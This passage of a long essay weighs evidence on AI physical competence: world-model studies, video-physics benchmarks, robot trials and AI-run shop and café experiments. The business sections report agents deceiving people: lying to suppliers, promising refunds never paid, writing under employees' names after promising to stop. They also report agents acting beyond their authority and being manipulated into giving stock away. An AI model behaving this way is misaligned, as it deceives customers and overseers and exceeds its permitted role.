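where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on examples of this force, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

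They also trained networks on the board game Othello. About 90% of the networks' preferred moves were legal. But when the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. It had learned enough about the board to continue a game, but not enough to reconstruct the whole position. Networks that represented the board better also did better when trained for new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

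In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with planets partly to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. It learned this imperfectly, and an agent that misjudges distances cannot find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, but adding random noise during training largely prevented this.

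Even then, the network learned Newton's forces accurately only when it could see just the two most recent positions. Two are enough because, over a short time Δt,

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) + (Δt)² × acceleration,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. (Here r stands for the planet's position, not just its distance from the sun.) When the network could see 100 positions, it relied on geometry, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. Researchers could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the forces less well.

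The network that saw more past positions made better long-range predictions, because one inaccurate position barely changes an ellipse fitted to many points. An agent that only had to point a telescope at a planet would do better with the ellipse, but one steering a spacecraft between planets would need to know the forces, since its engines would take it off any ellipse.

The two teams' results are therefore compatible. A transformer can represent the right law, but one that predicts accurately may not. Liu and colleagues also relied on prior knowledge that a machine exploring an unknown field would lack. They chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's laws, and they found the forces because they knew to look for them.

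### Films that look right

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests how well video generators predict what everyday objects will do. The researchers filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, which gave 396 videos. They gave each generator either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, then compared the next five seconds it generated with the real footage. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, scores where, when and how much things move, as well as how closely the pixels match. A score of 100 means a generated video is as close to the real one as a second take of the same experiment.

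The best of the eight systems scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When another AI model was shown a real video and one generated by Sora, it identified the fake only 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. A different system was asked to show a burning match being lowered into water. In its video, a candle appeared and caught fire as the flame touched the water.

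Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but eight systems are too few to rule out a correlation. They also admitted that Sora lost points for changing the camera angle, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than an error about physics.

The 2025 scores are out of date, and the test had faults. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear instructions or irrelevant movements in more than half of its items. Some instructions misdescribed the experiment, and others left out facts that even a person would need, such as how fast a ball was rolling. The researchers corrected these problems and tested six newer systems. The corrections moved one system from first place to third and another from fourth to last. Clearer instructions helped Sora 2 most, largely because they stopped the camera from moving.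 Sora 2 also did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a score for a commercial system may not stay valid for long.

These tests are weak evidence about robots. They penalise a video generator for putting a splash in the wrong place, but a robot carrying a bucket can usually ignore where a splash lands. They also provide little evidence about control, because the generators do not choose actions or see the results. They do show that a model's ability to generate a convincing video of a robot at work is poor evidence that it could guide a real one.

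### A theorem about general agents

The evidence so far concerns what particular systems have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked instead what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned. Brooks had argued that a robot could use the world as its own best model. Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that is good at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They assume the following:

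- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions have fixed probabilities.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to n successive steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

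Let p be the probability that a given action takes the environment from one given state to another. Someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then calculate an estimate p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is 0.5 and n is 101, the estimate for a perfect agent is off by at most 0.07. For an agent half as successful as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.10. Agents that can pursue longer goals therefore need more accurate models, even if they often fail.

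The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a shove gets a block onto its target 70% of the time. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then get at most k successes in 100 shoves, or press a green button and then get more than k. A good agent presses green if k is 20 and red if k is 90, because it aims for the more likely result. The researcher tries every k, finds that the agent switches from green to red at about 70, and infers from these choices alone that the probability is about 0.7. An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when the two results are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less precise.

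Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need to contain such a model. They then tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents violated the last assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover fairly accurate probabilities if the agents did well on average.

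*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by extending the result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that good performance on a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that do not choose at random. His result for agents that cannot see everything defines success by the true state of the world, so, oddly, an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. He notes that this result fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if the agent had to be quick.

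The theorem shows that an agent that is good at all these goals contains a world model. It does not show that any existing agent is this general, and nobody has shown that any robot on a building site is. A Roomba can clean a floor without such a model because it pursues so few goals. Richens and colleagues also point out that they proved only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

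The theorem does not support the transfer claim either. An agent that met these conditions for office work would have to contain a model of that work, but the model could leave out friction entirely. If anything, the theorem shows that such an agent might have a lot left to learn, because Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where developers cannot obtain such a model in advance, the agent will have to learn on the job, and it can learn only as fast as it can interact with its surroundings.

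### People with false theories

People also act well without knowing the correct laws. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues showed university students drawings of curved tubes lying flat and asked them to draw the path a ball would take after leaving each tube. The ball travels in a straight line because nothing pushes it sideways any more. Many students drew a path that kept curving. McCloskey later compared their beliefs to the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries its motion within it until the motion runs out.

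People who draw the wrong path may still recognise the right one. When the psychologist Mary Kaiser and colleagues showed people moving pictures of the ball, most judged the straight path to be the natural one. They seem to have had a better model for watching motion than for reasoning about it.

False beliefs can still make an action fail. McCloskey and colleagues had students drop a ball onto a target while walking. Many let go directly above the target, so the ball kept moving forward as it fell and landed beyond it. Someone who did this every day would soon learn to let go earlier, whatever she believed about impetus.

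A machine can therefore be as competent as most people without recovering Newton's law. But the students' mistakes followed a fairly consistent theory, whereas the formulas that Vafa and colleagues extracted from their network changed from one sample to the next. Inconsistent errors are harder to correct, because what an agent learns from one may not help with the next.

### How accurate a model has to be

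The robot with the block got close to its target with a model that was wrong by more than a tenth. A much worse model would also have worked. Suppose the block always slides c times as far as the robot predicts, and the robot can push from either side. If it starts at a distance D and aims exactly at the target each time, the distance left after n shoves is

D × |1 − c|ⁿ.

If the block slides only half as far as predicted each time, five shoves cut its distance from the target from 30 centimetres to less than one. Correcting after each shove fails here only if the block slides at least twice as far as predicted, because each shove then overshoots by at least the distance it was meant to cover. Frequent correction can even keep a chaotic system on course, as with the ball among the pegs, but it fails if the agent notices a mistake too late or cannot undo it.

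Long plans require more accurate predictions than short ones, because each predicted step starts from the errors of the one before. An agent can avoid much of this accumulated error by replanning after every step, but not if it has to commit early, for example by ordering steel.

An ironworker on a bridge can manage with a rough idea of how a girder will swing because he can correct his grip. The bridge's designer gets no second attempt, but can use Newton's laws, tables of measured strengths and software. An artificial agent could use these too, so its learned world model would not have to contain Newton's law of force, just as the ironworker's does not.

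Tasks are hardest when an artificial agent gets only one attempt and has no good equations for predicting the result. Examples include judging whether wet concrete will flow around dense reinforcement or how far disturbed soil will slump. For these, the agent would need either an experienced builder's tacit knowledge or a way to test a small sample first.

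## What robots controlled by AI do in factories and homes

Companies now run AI-controlled robots on production lines and test them in strangers' homes, so the claim can be compared with results. Nearly all these results come from the companies themselves.

### How developers train a robot model

Many newer robots run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and outputs movements. Developers often start with a model already trained on text and images. In Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that such a model has already learned something about what a teapot is before anyone teaches the robot to lift one.

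The standard way to teach a robot movements is teleoperation. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson describes operators who move a second copy of the robot by hand, or wear a virtual-reality headset, and repeat an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Developers then train the network to produce the operator's movements from the same images. A robot trained this way rarely does better than its operator. If it drifts into a position that no operator demonstrated, it has no example to follow.

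Video of people at work is easier to collect because recording it doesn't require a robot. The American company Figure pays people to film their chores and jobs through an app called Index. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that the app receives 30 minutes of video every second, and that each 1,000 hours contains 373 different tasks in 116 places. Such videos contain no motor commands, and Figure still trains its model on separate data for each task. For *RDT2*, people instead used a hand-held device to record more than 10,000 hours of household demonstrations.

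Robots can also improve through practice. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the results of a robot's actions and adjusts the network so that successful actions become more likely. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) tested this on four tasks with a real robot. Training on demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 43.4%, and reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised it to 75.1%. In the same study, π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded 61.4% of the time. Researchers outside a company have seldom measured its robot model, and in this case they were comparing it with their own.

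Letting a real robot experiment freely is expensive, so a person often watches and corrects it. The method in *BEE* (2026) learns how people would correct a proposed movement and how much those corrections vary. For example, people might all line up a plug in the same place but push it in at different speeds. The robot must follow the corrections where people agree, but can look for a better movement where they differ. The method averaged a 91.2% success rate across three real tasks and a simulated one, compared with 57.5% for the better of two rival methods.

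A large model that understands instructions is too slow to control fingers directly, so Figure's *Helix* joins two networks. According to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, the larger one has about 7 billion parameters and interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes a list of numbers representing the goal to a network of 80 million parameters, which sends commands to the joints 200 times a second. The smaller network can therefore correct a movement without waiting for the larger one. Binder relies on this kind of combination.

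### Factories

The table gives factory results that robot makers and their customers have reported.

| Robot and factory | Task | Running time | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuavo at ZhaoFeng, a maker of wheel bearings | Loading parts | About 1,000 hours in a year | Over 98% | 35–40 seconds; a skilled worker takes about 15 |
| AGIBOT G2 at Longcheer, June 2026 | Putting tablet computers into test equipment | 64 hours over six days | 99.99% | In April, 310 units an hour, as many as two human stations |
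| Xiaomi, March 2026 | Fitting self-tapping nuts to a car part | 3 hours | 90.2% | Within the line's 76-second cycle |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Fitting the same nuts | Not stated | 98%; people reach about 99% | Not stated |
| Xiaomi, November 2026 | Sorting panels for car consoles | 8 hours 5 minutes | Not stated | Enough for the station's daily needs, according to Xiaomi |

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes 15 Kuavo robots at 15 workstations, which have handled more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours. The hours are presumably a total for all the robots, since that rate is about one part a minute. If so, each robot worked only about 67 hours in the year. When the robots arrived, they could not hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. The article says oil stains, passing workers and changes in lighting are hard to reproduce elsewhere,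 and that only data from the production line raised the success rate above 98%.

AGIBOT (2026) broadcast its June trial live. Its robots carried out 64,828 tasks and the line produced 17,625 tablets. A success rate of 99.99% means that about six tasks failed. A live broadcast is harder to manipulate than an edited film, but AGIBOT did the counting itself. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) says that eight robots took part and that the trial ran around the clock, which cannot be right if they worked 64 hours in six days. Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* says they worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which fits the 64-hour total. It also says they had already been doing the job on a secondary line since December.

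Reports of an earlier eight-hour shift, in April, show how loosely people use such figures. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks without an error. The Financial Daily, apparently describing the same shift, reports a success rate above 99.5%, which would allow up to 11 errors. By the formula in *Physical AI*, even 2,283 tasks without an error are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.13%, which is 13 times the rate that AGIBOT claimed in June.

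Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, cut its robots' failure rate for fitting nuts from almost one in 10 to one in 50 within four months. At one operation every 76 seconds, a robot with that failure rate would still fail about once an hour. CHIP (2026) points out that nobody outside the company knows how Xiaomi counted attempts or how often people had to step in.

The November shift involved large, flexible panels that can bend as a robot lifts them. Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* notes that the robots stopped twice to recharge. The length of these stops is unknown, and the eight hours may not include them. One robot dropped a panel, and a wheeled robot picked it up. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) points out that Xiaomi did not say how many panels the robots sorted, how often they failed or whether people helped.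 In July the robots had succeeded at this task 90% of the time. Without a comparable figure for November, the longer shift is evidence that the robots can work for longer, but not that they have become more reliable.

UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, gives a more modest estimate that its Walker S2 robots achieve 30 to 50% of a human worker's productivity, according to Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. A person also has to change the robot's hands when it moves to a different kind of task. UBTech hopes to reach 80% by 2027. A company that sells robots has little reason to understate their productivity, so UBTech's estimate is fairly strong evidence that its robots were still much less productive than people.

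A longer trial took place at BMW's plant in South Carolina in 2025. Market Business News reports that Figure's robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. BMW had to install extra safety barriers and improve the plant's 5G coverage.

The best robots seem to be about as reliable as people at a single operation that engineers have prepared carefully, and AGIBOT's may be as fast. But these robots needed weeks or months of preparation, whereas a factory worker can usually move to another station after a short explanation. City News Service reports that nobody expects humanoid robots to take over welding, painting or wire harness assembly in car factories for at least eight years.

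### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The most informative trial in homes took place in September 2026, when Figure sent its robots into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots had trained for these tasks elsewhere, but they had never encountered the homes or the toys, towels and bedding in them.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules Figure set in advance. A robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold a towel so the corners met within an inch. To make a bed, it had to put the pillows in place and pull the duvet up smoothly, with a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. A partly finished task counted as a failure, as did any attempt in which a person had to intervene for safety.

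Levi reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Figure also tested an otherwise identical model that had not learned from the Index videos, and it succeeded only about 9% of the time. This is good evidence that learning from videos of people helped, as the V-JEPA 2 results would suggest.

Figure counted the failures in its trial, but it ran and scored the trial itself. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that independent reviewers have not checked the results. The trial also had no human comparison group, though most adults could presumably finish these chores nearly every time.

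More video may improve the robots further. Figure trained four models on different amounts of video, the largest eight times the smallest, and the models' errors in predicting movements fell steadily as the amount increased. Figure also accurately predicted the largest model's error before training it. But it measured the errors on recorded data, so the trend does not show how many more beds a robot would make.

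Home robots already on offer may still depend on people. Buyers of 1X's NEO, for example, can arrange for a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores.

### Holson's fifteen tasks

The fifteen challenges that Brooks cited date from September 2025. Holson chose everyday tasks that he thought would require new techniques.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob | Push open a self-closing door | Pull open a self-closing door and go through |
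| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window with a spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a lock with a key |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge | Wash peanut butter off the robot's own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

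Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15. IHMC Robotics opened the door with the round knob, and Sunday Robotics rolled up the socks.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company adapted an existing model using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. Its robot could not hang up a shirt because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules forbid. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a Chinese company's robot later peeled an orange, but this appears to be the company's own claim.

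To earn a medal, a robot has to complete the task only once, on its own and in an uncut video, and it may take up to ten times as long as Holson did. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of their attempts on average. The company also made one task easier by letting the robot pick the key up from a table, whereas Holson's rules require someone to drop a whole keyring into its hand.

The results still surprised Holson, who had thought some tasks would require a sense of force or hands with many fingers. Physical Intelligence's robots had neither, but the model can infer the force from a wrist camera that shows how far a knife presses into the bread. This weakens Brooks's argument about touch for tasks where the force visibly bends something.

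Holson once thought home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six. He thinks the main obstacles are reliability and safety. A robot that can turn one sock inside out may fail with another sock, on a different table or in different light. He estimates that each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data.

### How small failure rates add up

If a task has n steps, the robot completes each with probability p, and the failures are independent, it completes the whole task with probability

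pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

A robot that succeeds at 98% of its steps is thus nearly useless for a job with 200 of them, unless it can recover from mistakes. The calculation also works backwards. If Figure's robots finished 56% of their attempts to tidy a room with 14 toys, they must have dealt with each toy successfully about 96% of the time. (The 56% is an average over all three chores, so this is only a rough illustration.)

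A single film of a robot completing a task is weak evidence that it can do so reliably. The Decoder reports that the company Figure has shown a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions without human help. A robot with a 98% success rate per action would complete all 61 about 29% of the time, and in five attempts it would have an 82% chance of at least one perfect performance.

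The factory results are different, because most of the tasks do not depend on earlier ones succeeding. If a robot drops one bearing, it can still load the next. Kuavo succeeds 98% of the time, so ZhaoFeng has to deal with one failure in 50 attempts, but a single failure does not make the whole shift a failure.

Being able to recover from mistakes can make a robot much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 98% of the time, and the robot always notices a failure and can try once more. It then fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens once in 2,500 steps, so its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 98%. But noticing a failure is often difficult. Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics, thinks the hardest part of a long task for a robot is recognising that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next. Some mistakes also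 cannot be undone. *BEE* points out that an error of a millimetre at a critical moment can destroy all the progress before it.

### Why better mathematics has not brought better hands

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence said that language models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at a gold-medal level but could not write the answer with a pencil. In 2026, AI systems produced research-level mathematics, while Figure's robots failed at nearly half of their household chores.

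Part of this contrast comes from what people count as success. A mathematical system can fail a hundred times and still produce a valuable proof, because an error usually wastes only computing time and someone can check the result before relying on it. But a robot that breaks one plate in a hundred is a poor dishwasher. A fairer comparison would measure how often a mathematical system solves a problem on its first attempt.

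The rest of the gap is real, and Physical Intelligence attributes it mainly to a shortage of recorded examples of physical skill. Strength and speed are less of a problem. In August 2026 two humanoid robots ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's record before crashing into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*.

These results count strongly against the claim that artificial agents can already match human competence in the physical world. By December 2026, robots could do some factory operations about as reliably as people, and they could sometimes make a bed in an unfamiliar house. But no company had shown a robot that could move from one ordinary job to another as an adult does, let alone build a bridge. The robots were improving quickly, so this conclusion may not stay true for long.

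The same results do not settle the transfer claim, because that claim concerns an agent that matches humans at cognitive work in general. AI systems surpass most people at mathematics but still fall short of them at some remote work, so their failures with socks and duvets are not counterexamples. Those failures do show that a system can be exceptional in one intellectual field without having manual skill.

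The two sets of results also came from different systems. Figure trained Helix 2.5, the model it used in the 30 homes, entirely on its videos of human behaviour before teaching it the three chores, and never trained it to do mathematics. Its failures are therefore weak evidence of how well a system that can do research-level mathematics would make a bed with the same body and the same amount of practice.

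Physical Intelligence made a more relevant comparison by testing an ordinary vision-language model, with no previous training on robots, on Holson's tasks. After training on the tasks, this model completed none of them and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the company's robot model. General knowledge from text and images was evidently not enough for the model to learn these skills from a few hours of demonstrations. This is limited evidence against the transfer claim, because a standard vision-language model of 2025 was far from matching an educated adult at cognitive work.

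## How AI agents run shops, laboratories and engineering tasks

A robot that struggles to handle socks could not do an ironworker's job on a bridge, but the bridge also needs a manager who orders steel, hires crews, checks their work and sorts out mistakes. Since 2025, several experiments have given language models a similar managerial role, with people or machines carrying out their instructions.

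The startup Andon Labs has run many of them. According to IntuitionLabs, Andon Labs aims to build an organisation that AI agents can run safely without human oversight. Its agents have made many mistakes, which can be roughly divided into failures of memory, perception and judgement. They lose track of something they once knew, lack or misread information about their surroundings, or decide badly even though they have the information they need. A stock list may fix the failures of memory and a camera those of perception, but failures of judgement are harder to fix.

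### The shop in the office fridge

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also posed as the wholesaler.

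Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two when asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Its worst loss came from tungsten cubes, which employees had begun ordering as a joke. It bought many of them and priced them below cost without doing any research.

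Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have forgotten its decision, since the shop's full history did not fit in its context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) and it had to rely on notes. Forgetting cannot explain why it granted the discounts in the first place, but Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

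In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was a required procedure for checking prices and delivery dates before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic.

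Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions also changed and the customers had grown tired of haggling.

Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. A large project staffed with copies of one engineer would have the same problem. A third agent, which only designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful because it had a separate job.

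Some of the remaining errors were serious. The agents were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a guard, which it had no authority to do, for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. When Anthropic lent a version of the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

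These are mostly failures of judgement, especially about whom to believe. An agent managing a building site would need the same judgement, because some suppliers overcharge and some subcontractors claim to have finished work they haven't started.

### A boutique and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease to open a gift shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). Luna soon bought too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026).

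Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) described the shop in April as "reportedly profitable". According to Slashdot, a reporter from the local news site SFGATE found the shop without customers and losing money fast in September. The April report is hard to rely on because a newly opened shop has had little time to pay rent or find out what won't sell.

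The company's café in Stockholm opened in the same month under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Starting with the lease, Mona drew up a prioritised list of tasks within days, including registering the food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a $13,000 deposit by the deadline. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two baristas. It also arranged electricity and internet service, and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that Mona sold one customer 300 coffee vouchers for $952 and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. This is a good deal of competent organising, much of it similar to what a site manager does before construction begins.

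The café spent its money quickly, though. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reported in May that it had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of an original budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. Futurism, Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) and tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* also describe strange purchases and shortcuts.

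| What Mona did | Probable kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Ordered thousands of rubber gloves for a handful of staff | Memory or judgement |
| Ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested a high-speed oven in which they would probably explode | Perception, then judgement |
| Bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Judgement |
| Sent the police a sketch of the street outside, which it had never seen | Perception |
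| Signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, because the supplier did not ask for Swedish digital ID | Judgement |
| Wrote to officials under an employee's name, promised to stop, then used another employee's name | Judgement, perhaps also memory |

Andon Labs blames the ordering errors on the context window. According to Futurism, the agent loses track of an old order once it drops out of the window. This would explain repeated orders for the same thing, but not the canned tomatoes, which were a poor choice the first time, or the eggs, since no earlier order would have revealed that the café had no stove.

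The baristas knew at once that the eggs were a mistake. They put the oddest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". They supplied physical common sense as well as doing the manual work, so the café's results show what Mona could do with two sensible people to correct it. But the table is a poor guide to how often Mona made mistakes, because funny mistakes get more attention than the daily bread orders that went through correctly.

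By June, the café had switched from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a barista said that the new version checked things more closely, but that most of the menu was unavailable. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that the agent stopped ordering fresh food altogether after unsold pastries went to waste over the summer. In November, the only thing to eat was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, so office workers and families who came in at lunchtime left.

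The agent had gone from buying too much to buying too little. This second error was one of judgement, because it had the sales figures and aimed at the wrong thing. Suppose a pastry costs c to buy and sells for p, and is worthless the next day. The expected gain from ordering the qth pastry is

p × P(D ≥ q) − c,

where P(D ≥ q) is the chance that customers want at least q pastries that day. If a pastry costs 10 kronor and sells for 40, the café should keep adding pastries as long as the next one has more than a 25% chance of selling. It would then have something left over on up to three days in four. An agent that tries to eliminate waste will order nothing, and it will also lose the coffee that people would have bought with the pastry.

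In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Some of this may not be the agent's fault, because the entrance is hard to find. A human manager with the same premises and budget might have failed too, but nobody ran a second café under a person for comparison.

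The newer models do much better in simulation. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' test of running a simulated vending-machine business for a year, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for the previous record holder, Gemini 3, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But the simulation leaves out physical problems such as an unmarked entrance or a missing stove. The agent also made some of its money in ways that would get a real shop into trouble. It promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices, according to Republic World. Since this stronger model was too ruthless where Claudius had been too generous in 2025, its higher profits do not clearly show better judgement.

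These businesses test the transfer claim only weakly, because an agent that mishandles a café's accounts and orders does not yet match people at cognitive work. The results are evidence against the claim that present systems match human competence in the physical world, even when that competence includes working through other people.

### Directing a robot

Andon Labs' *Butter-Bench* (2025) comes closer to the comparison that the transfer claim requires, because people and language models directed the same robot. It was a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The robot could already drive itself, so the models only had to give it high-level instructions. The task was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Andon Labs split it into parts, such as finding the packages, working out which one held the butter, planning a route in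 several stages, noticing that the person had moved, and waiting until he had picked up the butter.

People completed 95% of the tasks on average, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. The models had the most trouble with planning routes in several stages and with social cues, such as waiting for the person to confirm that he had the butter. A version of Gemini that Google trained for robots did no better than the ordinary one.

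The robot's body cannot explain the gap, since people did well with the same robot, and a lack of manual skill cannot explain it either, since the task required none. Some of the failures were in perception. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, kept turning the robot to look for the right package until it lost track of which way the robot was facing. Leaving before anyone had taken the butter is better described as a failure of judgement. But these models, like the café's agent, also did worse than people at desk work, so the result is only weak evidence against the transfer claim.

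Project Fetch, the experiment with the robot dog, shows how quickly AI agents can improve at one kind of engineering task. Participants had to connect a computer to the dog's camera and lidar, write programs to steer it and recognise a beach ball, track its path, and have it bring the ball back by itself. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the dog without human help. When Ilie and colleagues tested Opus 4.7, a researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands.

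| | Time for the four tasks both teams had finished |
|---|---|
| Team with only the internet, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The model's figure is an average of three trials, which took similar times. The model wrote about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude. It chose an outdated method for recognising the ball, but got it to work.

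All four tasks are programming, and the gain did not extend to bringing back the ball. Opus 4.7 could get the dog behind the ball and knock it roughly towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to return it there. The novices' programs had failed in the same way. With a hand-held controller and some practice, though, the novices could nudge the ball back. They saw it drifting off course, connected the drift to what they had just done, and adjusted their next push.

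That is the same kind of correction that let the robot with the block reach its target despite a poor model of friction. Programming the correction was apparently harder than making it by hand. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that worked, so the task was possible with that dog and ball. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software, but they had not shown this.

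### Laboratories without a chemist at the bench

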